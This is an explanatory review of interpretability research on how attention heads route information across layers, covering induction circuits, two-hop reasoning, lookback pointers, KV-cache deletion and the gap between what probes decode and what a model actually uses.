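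The sum can be hard to use. A hundred active features at each position make 10,000 pairs, and even a full account of one score doesn't determine the attention weight, which also depends on all the other tokens' scores. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) still describes the field as lacking tools for understanding why a model attends to a given token. Its method looks for a few interpretable subspaces in which queries and keys have to match for a head to give a high score.

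A single head may not be the right unit either, because models may spread one attention function across several heads, just as they can spread a concept across several neurons. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues discuss this possibility in *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic, partly because it happened in a toy model. If it is common in large models, removing one head damages part of several functions, and some apparent backup heads could be parts of a single mechanism.

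Researchers can also look for important heads without ablating anything. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) compares what a head writes with what it would write if it attended to each type of token as it does on average. The heads that deviate most include many already known from research on in-context learning. Selecting function vector heads this way worked about as well as the usual causal method and took only one forward pass. Self-repair can't distort the measurement, since nothing has been removed. But it shows only that a head is doing something specific to the context, and researchers still need an intervention to find out whether the model relies on that head.

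### How many heads a circuit needs

Recent work suggests that an induction circuit can be causally important with only a few heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* applies one procedure to models ranging from 51 million parameters to a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion. The procedure selects every head that attends far more to the relevant earlier token than to other positions, removes these heads together, and compares the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers. The induction circuits had three to six heads. Across all the abilities studied, circuits had three to 11 heads, and their size grew more slowly than the total number of heads.

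These counts depend on the cutoff. In Pythia 1B, three heads gave the induction target at least 50 times the baseline attention, six gave it at least 30 times, and 11 gave it at least 10 times. The three strongest accounted for 94% of the effect of ablation on accuracy, but accuracy was only about 4% before ablation.

The circuits are also smaller than Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit for indirect object identification, partly because this study uses a less demanding definition of "circuit". Here, an induction circuit is a set of heads with the same attention pattern. It leaves out the previous-token heads that induction normally requires, and the procedure tests whether the model gets worse without the set, not whether the set could do the task alone. Wang and colleagues' circuit covers several successive steps and includes ten heads that either work against the correct answer or mostly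 act as backups for other heads.

The smallest model in the study provides a cleaner test. It learned to recall a code word from earlier in the text in all six training runs, each with a different random seed. In one run, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from about 96% to about 20%, while removing four random heads from the same layer did not reduce it. Each run used a different set of heads. Knowing which heads one model needs therefore does not tell us which heads another needs, even if both have the same design and learned the same task.

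## Multi-step reasoning and the order of layers

An induction head completes a phrase that the text already contains. Reasoning often needs a conclusion that the text doesn't state and that the model has to build from two or more facts. If a transformer does this within a single pass, the order of its layers limits it, because heads can read only what earlier layers wrote. The first step must be finished before the layers that carry out the second. A model could therefore hold every relevant token in its cache and still give the wrong answer because an intermediate result came too late.

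### A two-step inference, layer by layer

Suppose a story says that Mira's passport is in the tin and that the tin is in the kitchen, and then asks which room the passport is in. Stripped down, the text is "passport tin, tin kitchen, passport", and the model has to follow two links, from "passport" to "tin" and from "tin" to "kitchen". Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer with one head per layer on strings of this kind. On this example, the finished model would work as follows:

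1. In layer 1, the second word of each pair reads from the first. The first "tin" now also carries "passport", and "kitchen" also carries "tin".
2. In layer 2, the final "passport" matches the "passport" that the first "tin" carries. It reads from that position and picks up "tin".
3. In layer 3, the final position uses "tin" as its query, matches the "tin" that "kitchen" carries, and reads "kitchen".

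Steps 1 and 2 are ordinary induction. Step 3 is induction again, with a query taken from what layer 2 retrieved (Q-composition). Guo and colleagues call this the sequential query mechanism. It follows one link per layer, so a chain of $k$ links takes $k+1$ layers.

If the heads of layers 2 and 3 swap places, the head that should look up "tin" runs while the final position still contains only "passport". By the time "tin" reaches that position, no layer is left to use it, so the model can't answer even though every token is still in the cache.

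A model could also join the two facts before the question arrives. In layer 2, it would use the "tin" stored at "kitchen" to find the first "tin" and copy "passport" from there to "kitchen". The final "passport" could then match "kitchen" directly in layer 3. Earlier theoretical work had suggested this arrangement, but the trained model learned the sequential one.

Guo and colleagues also reduced the sequential mechanism to three numbers, which shows how weakness in one step spreads to the next. Let $S(u,M) = e^u/(e^u+M)$ be the attention weight on a token with score $u$ when $M$ other tokens score zero. The strengths of the three reads are then

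$$w_1 = S(\alpha, M_1), \qquad w_2 = S(\beta\, w_1, M_2), \qquad w_3 = S(\gamma\, w_1 w_2, M_2).$$

Each score depends on how well the earlier reads worked. Suppose $\gamma = 6$ and 20 other tokens compete. If the first two reads are perfect, "kitchen" gets a weight of 0.95. If each has a strength of 0.7, the weight drops to 0.49. Improving one read therefore helps little until the others work, which is why the mechanism appears suddenly in training. With five chains in each text, the three-layer model was no more accurate than random guessing among the five possible endings until about step 400, then jumped to nearly perfect accuracy around step 800.

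### How depth grows with the number of steps

Following one link per layer is not the best a transformer can do. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task called $k$-hop induction heads, in which each answer tells the model what to look up next. For a text $X$, they define

$$\text{find}^1(i) = \max\{\,j \le i : X_{j-1} = X_i\,\}, \qquad \text{find}^k(i) = \text{find}^1(\text{find}^{k-1}(i)),$$

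and the correct output at position $i$ is the token at position $\text{find}^k(i)$, or a blank if the search fails. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a". The most recent earlier "a" came just before the "b" at position 7, so "b" is the one-hop answer. Looking back from that "b", the previous "b" came just before "c", so the two-hop answer is "c".

The number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hops. Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with one head per layer and vectors of fixed length can do the task with

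$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers. Two layers handle one hop, three handle two, and six handle 16. The saving comes from working at all positions at once. Once every position has recorded where one hop leads, it can read from that place where the next hop leads, and so obtain a two-hop pointer. Another layer joins two of these into a four-hop pointer.

If a standard conjecture about parallel computers holds, no transformer of modest width can do much better on long chains. The training results matched the theory. On texts of 100 tokens drawn from four letters, four-layer models learned up to four hops, five-layer models up to eight, and six-layer models up to 16. The six-layer models can't have been following one link per layer, since 16 hops would then take 17 layers. Their attention patterns also resembled the construction in the proof.

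The saving disappears in recurrent networks, which carry a running state along the text. They need either $k$ layers or a state whose size grows with the length of the text. This result covers only purely recurrent models, not hybrids with some attention layers.

Given the theorem, a shortage of layers is unlikely to be the reason ordinary transformers fail at two hops. A model with 80 layers would have far more depth than it needs if all its layers could do the same kind of work, but in trained models they often can't.

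### Facts the model recalls from its weights

Some two-step questions depend on facts from training rather than from the prompt. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model has to identify John Lennon as the performer and then Yoko Ono as his wife. Lennon is the bridge entity, which the prompt never names. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) examined separately how often a model recalls the bridge entity and how often it then uses that entity for the second step.

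In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced both hops through six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata and removed those a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, they dropped the question above if the model also gave Yoko Ono for "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly when asked separately.

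To see what a vector contained, the researchers copied it into another prompt and had the model describe the entity it found there. Lennon's name typically became readable at the word "Imagine" in the early layers, and Yoko Ono's became readable at the end of the prompt several layers later. Information moved between the two positions mostly in the middle layers. This suggests that the model does the two hops in order.

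The order is less clear at the end of the prompt. In three of the six models, the answer became readable there slightly earlier, on average, than the bridge. This doesn't contradict the sequence, because the two averages cover different sets of questions. But the model may not need to move the bridge to the last position in readable form.

Biran and colleagues suspected that some failures happen because the bridge appears after the layers that hold the second fact. They tested this with back-patching, which inserts the vector from a late layer at the same position in an earlier layer and runs the model from there. The layers in between then process the vector a second time.

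| Model | Layers | Average layer where the bridge first appears, right answers | Same, wrong answers | Failures repaired at the end of the first hop | Failures repaired at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
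| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

The repairs show that these models often had the information they needed but failed to combine it in the right order. But the percentages are based on a lenient criterion. A failure counts as repaired if any combination of source and target layer gives the right answer, and a 32-layer model has about 500 combinations. Biran and colleagues say back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which combination will work.

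The evidence that failures come from a late bridge is also mixed. The delay is clear in Llama 3 8B, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge appeared slightly earlier when the model was wrong. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge was readable in 46% of cases whether or not the answer was right. Finding a name in a model's vectors therefore doesn't mean that the model will use it. Barez and colleagues warn more generally about conclusions drawn from the presence of information in a network.

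These results are still some of the best evidence that stored information can be unusable. Lennon's name isn't in the prompt, but once the model has computed it, the name becomes part of the vectors at "Imagine" and can enter that token's cache entries in later layers. If the layers that retrieve facts about Lennon's marriage have already run, later heads can read the stored name, but the model can't use it to retrieve those facts.

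*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same gap in studies from 2024 and 2025, where models retrieved the right bridge entity but their higher layers often didn't use it. It also notes that the failures vary between subjects and settings, so a fixed limit on depth doesn't explain them well.

A model may still have memorised the answer after seeing both facts together in training. Biran and colleagues' filtering removes some of these cases but can't remove them all. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) uses a stricter design, in which models learn invented facts through further training. The training data contain two-step questions about some of these facts, to encourage the model to learn to combine facts, but only single-step questions about the facts used in the test. If the model then answers a two-step test question correctly without written reasoning,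 it must have combined the facts.

### Two facts in the prompt

If both facts are in the prompt, the model has to connect the right pair, but it doesn't have to find them in particular layers. Guo and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on six templates. One names a man's son and that son's child, then has the model complete a sentence about whose grandfather the man is. The model did well with one such chain of facts in the prompt. When they added a second, irrelevant chain, the probability of the right answer fell by about half, and the irrelevant chain's ending became about as likely as the right one.

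The model's success with a single chain is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model that picks any name that ends a chain will always be right if the prompt contains only one chain. The small three-layer model did this at one stage. It had learned to rule out the bridges, because a bridge also appears as the start of another link, and it guessed among the remaining names.

Guo and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B further on 1,000 prompts, each with one relevant and one irrelevant chain. Afterwards, the model usually answered correctly even with five chains in the prompt. They conclude that it had switched from guessing to the sequential mechanism. The evidence that it stopped guessing is convincing, but it could equally have switched to the mechanism that joins the facts before the question appears, which would also work with any number of chains. They didn't intervene on the larger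 model's heads, so it's unclear which of the two it uses.

With one irrelevant chain, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B. With more irrelevant chains, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 gave the right answer a higher probability, and OLMo gave it a lower one. These are small base models from 2023 and 2024, so their failure is weak evidence of what current models can do. But it shows that a model can store both facts, and use either alone, without having a reliable way to connect them.

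### Pointers and addresses

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of much larger models on a task that requires connecting several pieces of a story. Two characters each fill an opaque container with a drink, say Bob with beer and Carla with coffee, and a question asks what one of them believes a container holds. If the character couldn't have seen it being filled, the right answer is "unknown".

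The researchers found a pattern they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of one piece of information. One copy, the address, goes to the token that stores content the model may need later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the position that will need the payload. When the pointer's query matches the address's key, a head reads the payload. Both sides of this match are copies of something elsewhere in the text, whereas in an induction head only one side is a copy and the current token supplies the other.

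In these stories, the copied information is mostly about order. The model labels Bob as the first character and Carla as the second, and it labels the containers and drinks in the same way. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, interventions gave this timetable:

| Layers | What the model has at that stage |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | Order labels at the characters and containers |
| 33–38 | Copies of those labels at each drink, beside the drink's own label |
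| 34–52 | The label of the right drink, such as "second", at the end of the prompt |
| 52–56 | A read from the drink with that label |
| After 56 | The drink itself at the end of the prompt |

Prakash and colleagues tested for the pointer using a second story with the characters in the opposite order and different drinks. In the original story, the first drink was "beer" and the second was "coffee", the right answer. In the second story, the right answer was "tea", the first drink. They copied the vector at the last token from the second story into the original one. Copying it after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The vector copied at those layers must have encoded "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

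Another experiment shows what happens when the two copies don't match. Some stories include a sentence about whether one character can see what the other does, and the model uses a further lookback to take this into account. The researchers changed this information by copying vectors from a story in which the character could see. In layers 24 to 31, changing only the sentence about seeing or only the question and answer tokens had no effect, but changing both together did. This is probably because a one-sided change leaves the pointer and address mismatched, so the head can't retrieve the payload even though it is still there.

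This comes close to directly demonstrating that a model can store content it can't reach. But the researchers caused the mismatch themselves, and the experiment doesn't show how often one arises in normal use. The stories also follow a fixed template with two characters, and the 80 test cases include only questions the model answered correctly. The main interventions replace all or part of the vector at a token, so they show which tokens and layers hold the information, but not which heads move it. Prakash and colleagues report the same mechanism in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B, and on a separate set of belief stories.

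### Rules over abstract variables

A model can also carry out steps on something more abstract than a word or its place in a list. In "dax wug dax, fep lom fep, tiv rok", the next word should be "tiv", because each group follows the pattern ABA. The words are meaningless, so the model has to work out the pattern and then apply it to new words. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied ABA and ABB patterns in Llama 3.1 70B, which completed 95% of them correctly after two examples. They found three groups of heads:

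- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the last word of each example with the earlier ones and write down its role, A or B.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, read these roles from the end of the prompt and predict which role comes next.
- Heads in later layers look up the word that has this role in the unfinished group. Yang and colleagues call them retrieval heads, a name that more often refers to heads that copy passages from a long text, so "lookup heads" is clearer here.

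To separate roles from words, the researchers prepared pairs of prompts. Each example ended in the same word in both prompts, but that word had role A in one and role B in the other. Since the word is the same, a head must carry the role if copying its output from one prompt to the other changes the answer. The researchers found the lookup heads by keeping the pattern fixed and swapping the words of the unfinished group.

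Yang and colleagues then switched off the heads in each group, beginning with the most influential. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero for all three groups. When they instead removed the least influential heads from the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same effect. These effects are large, but an early version of the study used only 20 prompts to find the heads and another 20 for the ablations.

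Symbolic induction heads have little in common with the induction heads that complete repeated text, as the scores for the two types had a correlation of only 0.11. Symbolic induction scores had a correlation of 0.86 with function vector scores, so on this task symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that carry a representation of the task. This helps explain what function vector heads do. At least here, they seem to do a kind of induction on roles instead of words.

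Yang and colleagues found all three groups of heads in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models they tested, but GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and showed no clear abstraction heads. Similar stages appeared when models solved analogies between letter strings and between words. For verbal analogies, however, the scores of individual heads correlated only weakly, or even negatively, with their scores on the other tasks. A model can apparently follow the same order of steps on different tasks while using different heads.

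A model can also have these stages without using them well. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel) tracked them in three model families as the number of examples grew, and found them working long before accuracy was high. Copying activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on prompts with no examples, and from 17% to 88% on prompts with one. The effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. A route therefore has to both exist and carry a strong enough signal.

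Li and Webb (2026) give a reason for caution about the whole sequence in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* When they trained models the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns, the models developed abstraction heads but neither of the other two groups. The models stored the last two words in separate parts of the vector at the end of the prompt. Later layers then rotated these parts according to the rule, so that the right word ended up where the output is read from.

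Li and Webb measured how far a model relied on roles by replacing role A with role B at the word that settles the pattern and counting how often the answer switched. The answer almost never switched with 200 training examples, but always did with 100,000 or more. A larger vocabulary and a wider range of rules also helped. But the same signs of abstract roles appeared in plain multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention heads.

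The abstract computation therefore doesn't inherently need attention, but a transformer still has to use attention to move the role from the example to the end of the prompt. The later steps can differ between models, even on the same puzzle.

### Writing the intermediate result down

The constraint from layer order applies within a single pass. If a model first writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", the name becomes part of the input to later passes, so every layer can process it, including the early ones that had already run when the model first worked out the name. Writing out intermediate steps before the answer is called chain of thought. It makes the intermediate result available to early layers, roughly as back-patching does, and Biran and colleagues expect it to be far more effective.

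Writing out tokens also loses information. A vector in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, while a token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 can convey at most 17 bits. Anything the model computed but didn't write remains in the vectors of earlier positions, where it can still be read only by layers after the one that computed it.

Sanford and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer can solve the $k$-hop task by writing intermediate tokens, but the number of tokens must grow in proportion to $k$ unless the layer is very wide. A deeper model needs only about $\log_2 k$ layers and no written steps. Replacing layers with text is therefore inefficient on this task, because the model writes one token at a time and loses the parallel computation that makes the deep solution short. Sanford and colleagues leave open how text trades off against depth in models with several layers, which include all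 practical models.

The written steps also add tokens to the cache, and the model has to find the right ones among them at later steps. *Thought Anchors* (2025), by Bogdan and colleagues, investigates which sentences of a written solution matter most to the rest. One of its measures relies on receiver heads, through which later sentences attend especially to certain earlier ones. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a sentence's broadcasting score as the attention it receives through these heads from sentences several steps later, and the sentences with high scores are the anchors.

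*Hiding in Plain Sight* applied the score to solutions written by reasoning models and found that many of the anchors were sentences that make a plan or check earlier work. These sentences influence how the solution continues without adding a fact or a calculation. The study is about protecting models from imitation, and it picks out these sentences because changing them could make a solution less useful for training another model while largely preserving its content and final answer.

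The sentence with the highest score need not be the one that states the intermediate result. A sentence tends to score higher when many later sentences attend to it. "The performer is John Lennon" might matter for only one later step, and would then score low even if the answer depended on it entirely. The score also measures only attention, so a high score doesn't show that a later step needs the sentence.

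### How far the evidence reaches

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues claim that reasoning depends on routes across layers. Part of this follows from the design of the standard transformer, in which only attention can combine information from tokens at different positions. The claim matters for memory only if it also means that models depend on a limited number of particular routes, and that these routes can fail while the tokens are still stored.

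The studies of belief stories and abstract patterns give good evidence that models use the proposed mechanisms in the tasks tested. Both studies use models with 70 billion parameters or more, and both interventions produced the specific wrong answers that the proposed mechanism predicts, which is hard to explain if the mechanism is wrong. But the researchers looked mostly at prompts the model had already answered correctly, which is sensible for finding a working mechanism but reveals little about how often it fails or what the model does when it fails.

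Evidence of failure in undamaged models is weaker. The late bridge in *Hopping Too Late* concerns knowledge from the weights, so it doesn't show a model failing to use a token from its prompt. The guessing in Llama 2 7B is closer, since the facts were in the prompt and the model didn't connect them. But the model lacked a route for connecting them from the start, rather than losing one while the tokens stayed in memory. A short period of training was enough to supply the route.

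Most of the tasks also have only two or three steps and a fixed wording, while a proof or a computer program may need hundreds of steps of different kinds. Models usually write such work out, which breaks it into many passes, each starting again at layer 1. A single pass then has less to do, and a model that fails to use a fact in one sentence may still use it in the next. None of these experiments traces heads through a long written solution, so we can't learn from them how often a lost route would change the final answer.

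## What makes a stored token usable

To show that a route failed while its tokens stayed in memory, researchers have to establish that the cache still held the tokens and that the model couldn't use them, and a wrong answer alone establishes neither. Heads also copy parts of a token's content to later positions as the model processes the text.

### Refining the four terms

Some eviction methods delete a token's entries in some heads and keep them in others, so *stored* means stored in the named head or, if no head is named, in at least one. A token is *reachable* only if the attention reads leading from it to the answer occur in layer order. Whether a stored token is *usable* depends on the question, because a route may deliver its content in a form that answers one question but not another. A token is *used* if its content changes the answer.

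Of these, "used" can be tested most directly. In the story about Mira's passport, we can replace "tin" with "box" before the model reads the text and see whether its answer changes too. "Usable" describes what the model could do with a token, so we have to test it with questions that need that token. The name "Mira" may not affect the model's answer about where the passport is and still be usable, which we could test by asking whose passport it is.

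Ananthanarayanan and colleagues distinguish retention, accessibility and utilization, which correspond to stored, reachable and used. They have no term for usable, although they describe tokens that survive but that the model is too inflexible to use. The extra term is useful because a usable token can go unused for a harmless reason, such as being irrelevant to the question.

### A graph of attention reads

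To make reachability exact, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues define a token-attention graph. Its nodes are pairs $(\ell, i)$ of a layer and a token position. It has an arrow

$$(\ell, i) \to (\ell, j)$$

if some head in layer $\ell$ gives position $j$ a weight above a threshold $\varepsilon \ge 0$ when it gathers information for position $i$. An answer token counts as reachable if a path of arrows leads to it from the question.

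As written, the definition doesn't work, because both ends of every arrow are in the same layer. Suppose tokens X, Y and Z appear in that order. If Y reads X in layer 1 and Z reads Y in layer 2, X's content can reach Z, but the graph has no path from Z to X because nothing connects the two layers. If both reads happen in layer 1, the graph has a path from Z through Y to X, but X's content can't reach Z by this path. All heads in a layer work in parallel, so Z receives only what Y contained before the layer ran. These two cases also contradict a footnote in the paper, which states that connecting each layer to the next would give the same reachability after relabelling.

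The repair is simple. Let $(\ell, i)$ stand for the residual stream at position $i$ after $\ell$ layers, and draw arrows in the direction in which information moves:

$$(\ell-1,\, i) \to (\ell,\, i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (\ell-1,\, j) \to (\ell,\, i).$$

The arrow on the left is the residual stream and always exists. The arrow on the right is an attention read, which exists if $j$ is not after $i$, the entry for $j$ is still in the cache when the model processes $i$, and some head in layer $\ell$ gives $j$ a weight above $\varepsilon$. A route from token $s$ to the answer position $t$ is a path from $(0, s)$ to $(L, t)$, where $L$ is the number of layers. Every arrow goes up one layer, so every route passes through the layers in order.

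The threshold is harder to fix, because softmax gives every visible token some weight. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (Lee and Clark, 2026) cites a proof that attention can't disconnect any visible token. If $\varepsilon = 0$, every stored token is one read away, so "reachable" just means "stored in at least one head".

A positive threshold doesn't solve the problem either, because whether a token is reachable depends on how it compares with its competitors, and no fixed cutoff can capture that. In START A B C A, the induction head gives B a weight of 0.99. Without the previous-token head, the weight falls to 0.2 and the model favours A, yet a threshold of 0.1 would still count B as reachable. A threshold of 0.5 classifies this case correctly but fails on longer texts. If 1,000 other tokens score 0 and B scores 6, B's weight is only 0.29, although every competitor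 has less than 0.001.

Even an attention weight close to 1 doesn't mean that the model uses a token. The previous-token head works at every position, so at the last A it reads almost entirely from C, which makes C reachable under any reasonable threshold. But the induction head's query depends only on the current token, so replacing C with D leaves the answer unchanged. The corrected graph shows where information could have gone, but researchers need an intervention to find out whether it affected the answer.

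### When a deletion matters

The same example shows why it matters when and where a deletion happens. Suppose the model has processed START A B C and is about to process the final A.

If the cache loses B's key and value in layer 2, the induction head can't read B. The other four positions all score 0, so each gets a weight of 0.25. B's entry in layer 1 survives, but no head there carries B to the last position. The previous-token head has also written B's identity into C's position, so a copy of the answer still exists. The induction head can't single out this copy, because C's key represents B and the query matches only keys that represent A. Even if the head put all its weight on C, it would copy C's own identity.

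Now suppose B is intact and the cache loses the first A in both layers. This does no harm, because B's key in layer 2 already contains A's identity. B's weight rises slightly, from 0.990 to 0.993, because there is one fewer token to attend to. The answer still depends on the first A, since the final A would have matched nothing if the text had begun START D B C. A token's content can therefore be used after its own entries are gone.

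But if the first A disappears before the model processes B, the previous-token head can't copy A into B's position, so B's key contains no trace of A. When the final A arrives, all four remaining positions score 0. B's entries are all in the cache and its value is correct, but the scores don't distinguish B from the other positions.

| Deletion | Tokens left in layer 2 | Weight on B | Is B usable? |
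|---|---|---|---|
| None | START, A, B, C, A | 0.990 | Yes |
| B, from layer 2 only | START, A, C, A | 0 | No |
| First A, after the model has processed B | START, B, C, A | 0.993 | Yes |
| First A, before the model processes B | START, B, C, A | 0.25 | No |

The two deletions of the first A leave the same tokens in the cache but different information in B's key, so a list of surviving tokens can't show whether B is usable. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues' main measure of loss relies on such a list, counting an answer token as gone only if it survives in no head. This measure would give B the same result after both deletions. It would also register no loss if B disappeared only from layer 2.

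Their graph for a compressed cache has the opposite fault. It removes every read of a deleted token, including reads from before the deletion. In the example, it would remove the link from A to B even though B's key already contains A.

This affects what compression experiments can show. In Ananthanarayanan and colleagues' default setting, the model processes the whole passage, then entries are deleted, and then the model sees the question. Deletion at that stage can't undo reads between passage tokens. It can only remove entries that the question and answer tokens would have read. Those later tokens may need several reads to combine facts, and a deletion can break that chain. But what happens to B in the last row of the table requires a system that deletes entries while more text is coming in, for example during a long generated answer.

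### Content held at a later token

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues prove that a model can't ground its answer in the text once every answer token has become unreachable, but they assume that the answer's content hasn't already been copied elsewhere. In a footnote, they call such copying a degenerate case and argue from their results that it must be limited under extreme compression. It may be common under milder compression.

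Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) report evidence for this in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They gave Pythia 2.8B short stories in which one character loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The model had to predict whether one of them feels excited or nervous. Some heads attended mostly to the comma after "John hates parties," and less to the words before it.

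The researchers tested how much the commas mattered by replacing value vectors with those from a story in which the preferences were reversed. They froze the attention patterns so that the model couldn't stop attending to the commas. Replacing the vectors at the words before the commas lowered the logit difference between the two moods by 38%. Replacing only those at the commas lowered it by 37%, and replacing both lowered it by 75%. A comma doesn't express a mood, so earlier heads must have put that information there.

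The summaries became more important with distance. When no irrelevant text followed each preference, changing the full stop at its end had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrase itself. With 18 irrelevant tokens in between, the ratio was 0.92, and with 22 it was 1.15.

Tigges and colleagues also tested real film reviews, using examples that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. They removed the sentiment direction, the direction in the model's vectors that best separates positive from negative text. Removing it at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%, so the commas accounted for nearly half of the loss, even though an eviction method might well score them as unimportant.

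These experiments changed vectors rather than deleting cache entries, but they suggest what a deletion would do. If a system removed "hates" after the model had processed the comma, the model could probably still tell that John would be nervous. It might not be able to quote the word, because the comma may hold only the sentiment. The harm from a deletion therefore depends on the question as well as the token.

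### Whether deleted entries can be restored

A system could perhaps rebuild deleted entries if other vectors contain so much of what a token contributed. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* describes the whole cache as redundant and proposes keeping one residual stream vector per token, then recomputing the keys and values from it when a layer uses them. In Gemma 3 4B, this vector takes 5 KB and the token's cache entries take 136 KB.

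The argument is partly correct because a layer's keys and values can be computed exactly from the vector that enters it. Sliding-window layers, which read only a recent stretch of text, are an exception in the study because their keys also depend on the position within the window.

But the paper also states that one saved vector serves all layers, which its equations contradict. The vector that enters the next layer also includes the attention output, which depends on the keys and values of earlier tokens. In the sequence START A B C A, B's embedding contains nothing about A. To rebuild B's layer 2 key from that embedding, the system has to run layer 1 attention again with A available.

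Saving a vector from a middle layer doesn't help. The system still has to rerun attention to get the entries for the layers above, and it generally can't recover the earlier tokens' entries for the layers below, which every new token needs as it passes through those layers.

A system can restore all the keys and values by running the whole text through the model again, but then it doesn't need the saved vector, only each token's vocabulary number, which takes a few bytes. To avoid rerunning attention, it would have to save one vector per layer. For Gemma 3 4B, those vectors would take 34 × 5 = 170 KB per token, more than the 136 KB of keys and values they would replace. By the same calculation, five of the six models in the study would need more memory than they do now. The exception is Qwen3 0.6B, which would need 56 KB instead of 112 KB.

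The experiments don't test whether one vector is enough. The researchers recorded the vector entering each layer separately to check that keys and values follow from the residual stream. They ran a full forward pass without a cache to compare generated text and benchmark scores. They also report that recomputing entries for 500 tokens can take a fifth to a third of the time needed to read them from memory. That comparison covers only the step from a layer's vector to its keys and values, not the attention and MLPs needed to obtain the vector.

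The cache is redundant in that it can be recomputed from the model and the full text, but that doesn't help a system that has deleted entries and doesn't go back to the text. If the system recomputes B without the first A, it will produce the key in the last row of the table, which the final A's query won't match.

### Decodable is not the same as used

Researchers often look for surviving information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from a model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the vectors contain information about the fact. But the probe has learned its own way of extracting that information, and the model may have no component that does the same.

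Suppose the vector at some position is $x = a\,u + z$, where the number $a$ encodes the fact, $u$ is a fixed direction and $z$ is everything else. A probe can learn $u$ and recover $a$. A later head receives only $W_Q x$, $W_K x$ and $W_V x$. If these matrices map $u$ to zero, the head behaves the same for every value of $a$. If the outputs of all other later components also don't depend on $a$, the fact is perfectly decodable but has no effect on the answer.

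Tigges and colleagues also found this difference when they compared several methods of finding the sentiment direction. Logistic regression, a standard linear probe, looks for the direction that best separates positive from negative words. Distributed alignment search looks for the direction along which a change most affects the model's answer. In GPT-2 small, the two directions classified the words with the most extreme values about equally well, with accuracies of 89% and 86%. In Pythia 1.4B, they swapped the values along each direction between positive and negative phrases from film reviews. Swapping along the probe's direction reversed 16.8% of the answers, while swapping along the direction from distributed alignment search reversed 53.5%. They caution that distributed alignment search can overfit and push a model into unnatural states, so some of that advantage may be artificial.

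*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses probes to show that models can locate an answer and still fail to give it, which the paper calls "know but don't tell". In one task, the prompt contained 100 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the partner of a given one. In another, it had to answer a question whose answer was in one of 30 documents. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer to predict, from the vector at the last token, which pair or document held the answer.

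In the task with identifiers, the probe could always find the right pair with almost perfect accuracy in at least one layer, even when the model answered wrongly. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B both showed this gap. In the task with documents, the best probe was also more accurate than the model's answers. In tests with up to 50 documents per prompt, the model answered less accurately when the probe's accuracy peaked in a later layer.

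The probe's success is hard to attribute to chance, since a random guess among 100 pairs would be right only 1% of the time. But comparing it with the model's answers isn't quite fair, because the probe only has to locate the answer, while the model has to reproduce a string of 32 random characters. A model that copied each character correctly 99% of the time would get the whole string right only 72% of the time, even if it always found the right pair.

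The probe also doesn't show that the answer has reached the last token. In the belief stories that Prakash and colleagues studied, the last token first held a pointer to the right drink, and a later layer used it to fetch the drink. A probe for location could succeed while the last token holds only the pointer. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a location and citing its content are distinct abilities. The link between late peaks and wrong answers is only a correlation. Information in the middle of a prompt may be harder both to locate and to copy, without either difficulty causing the other.

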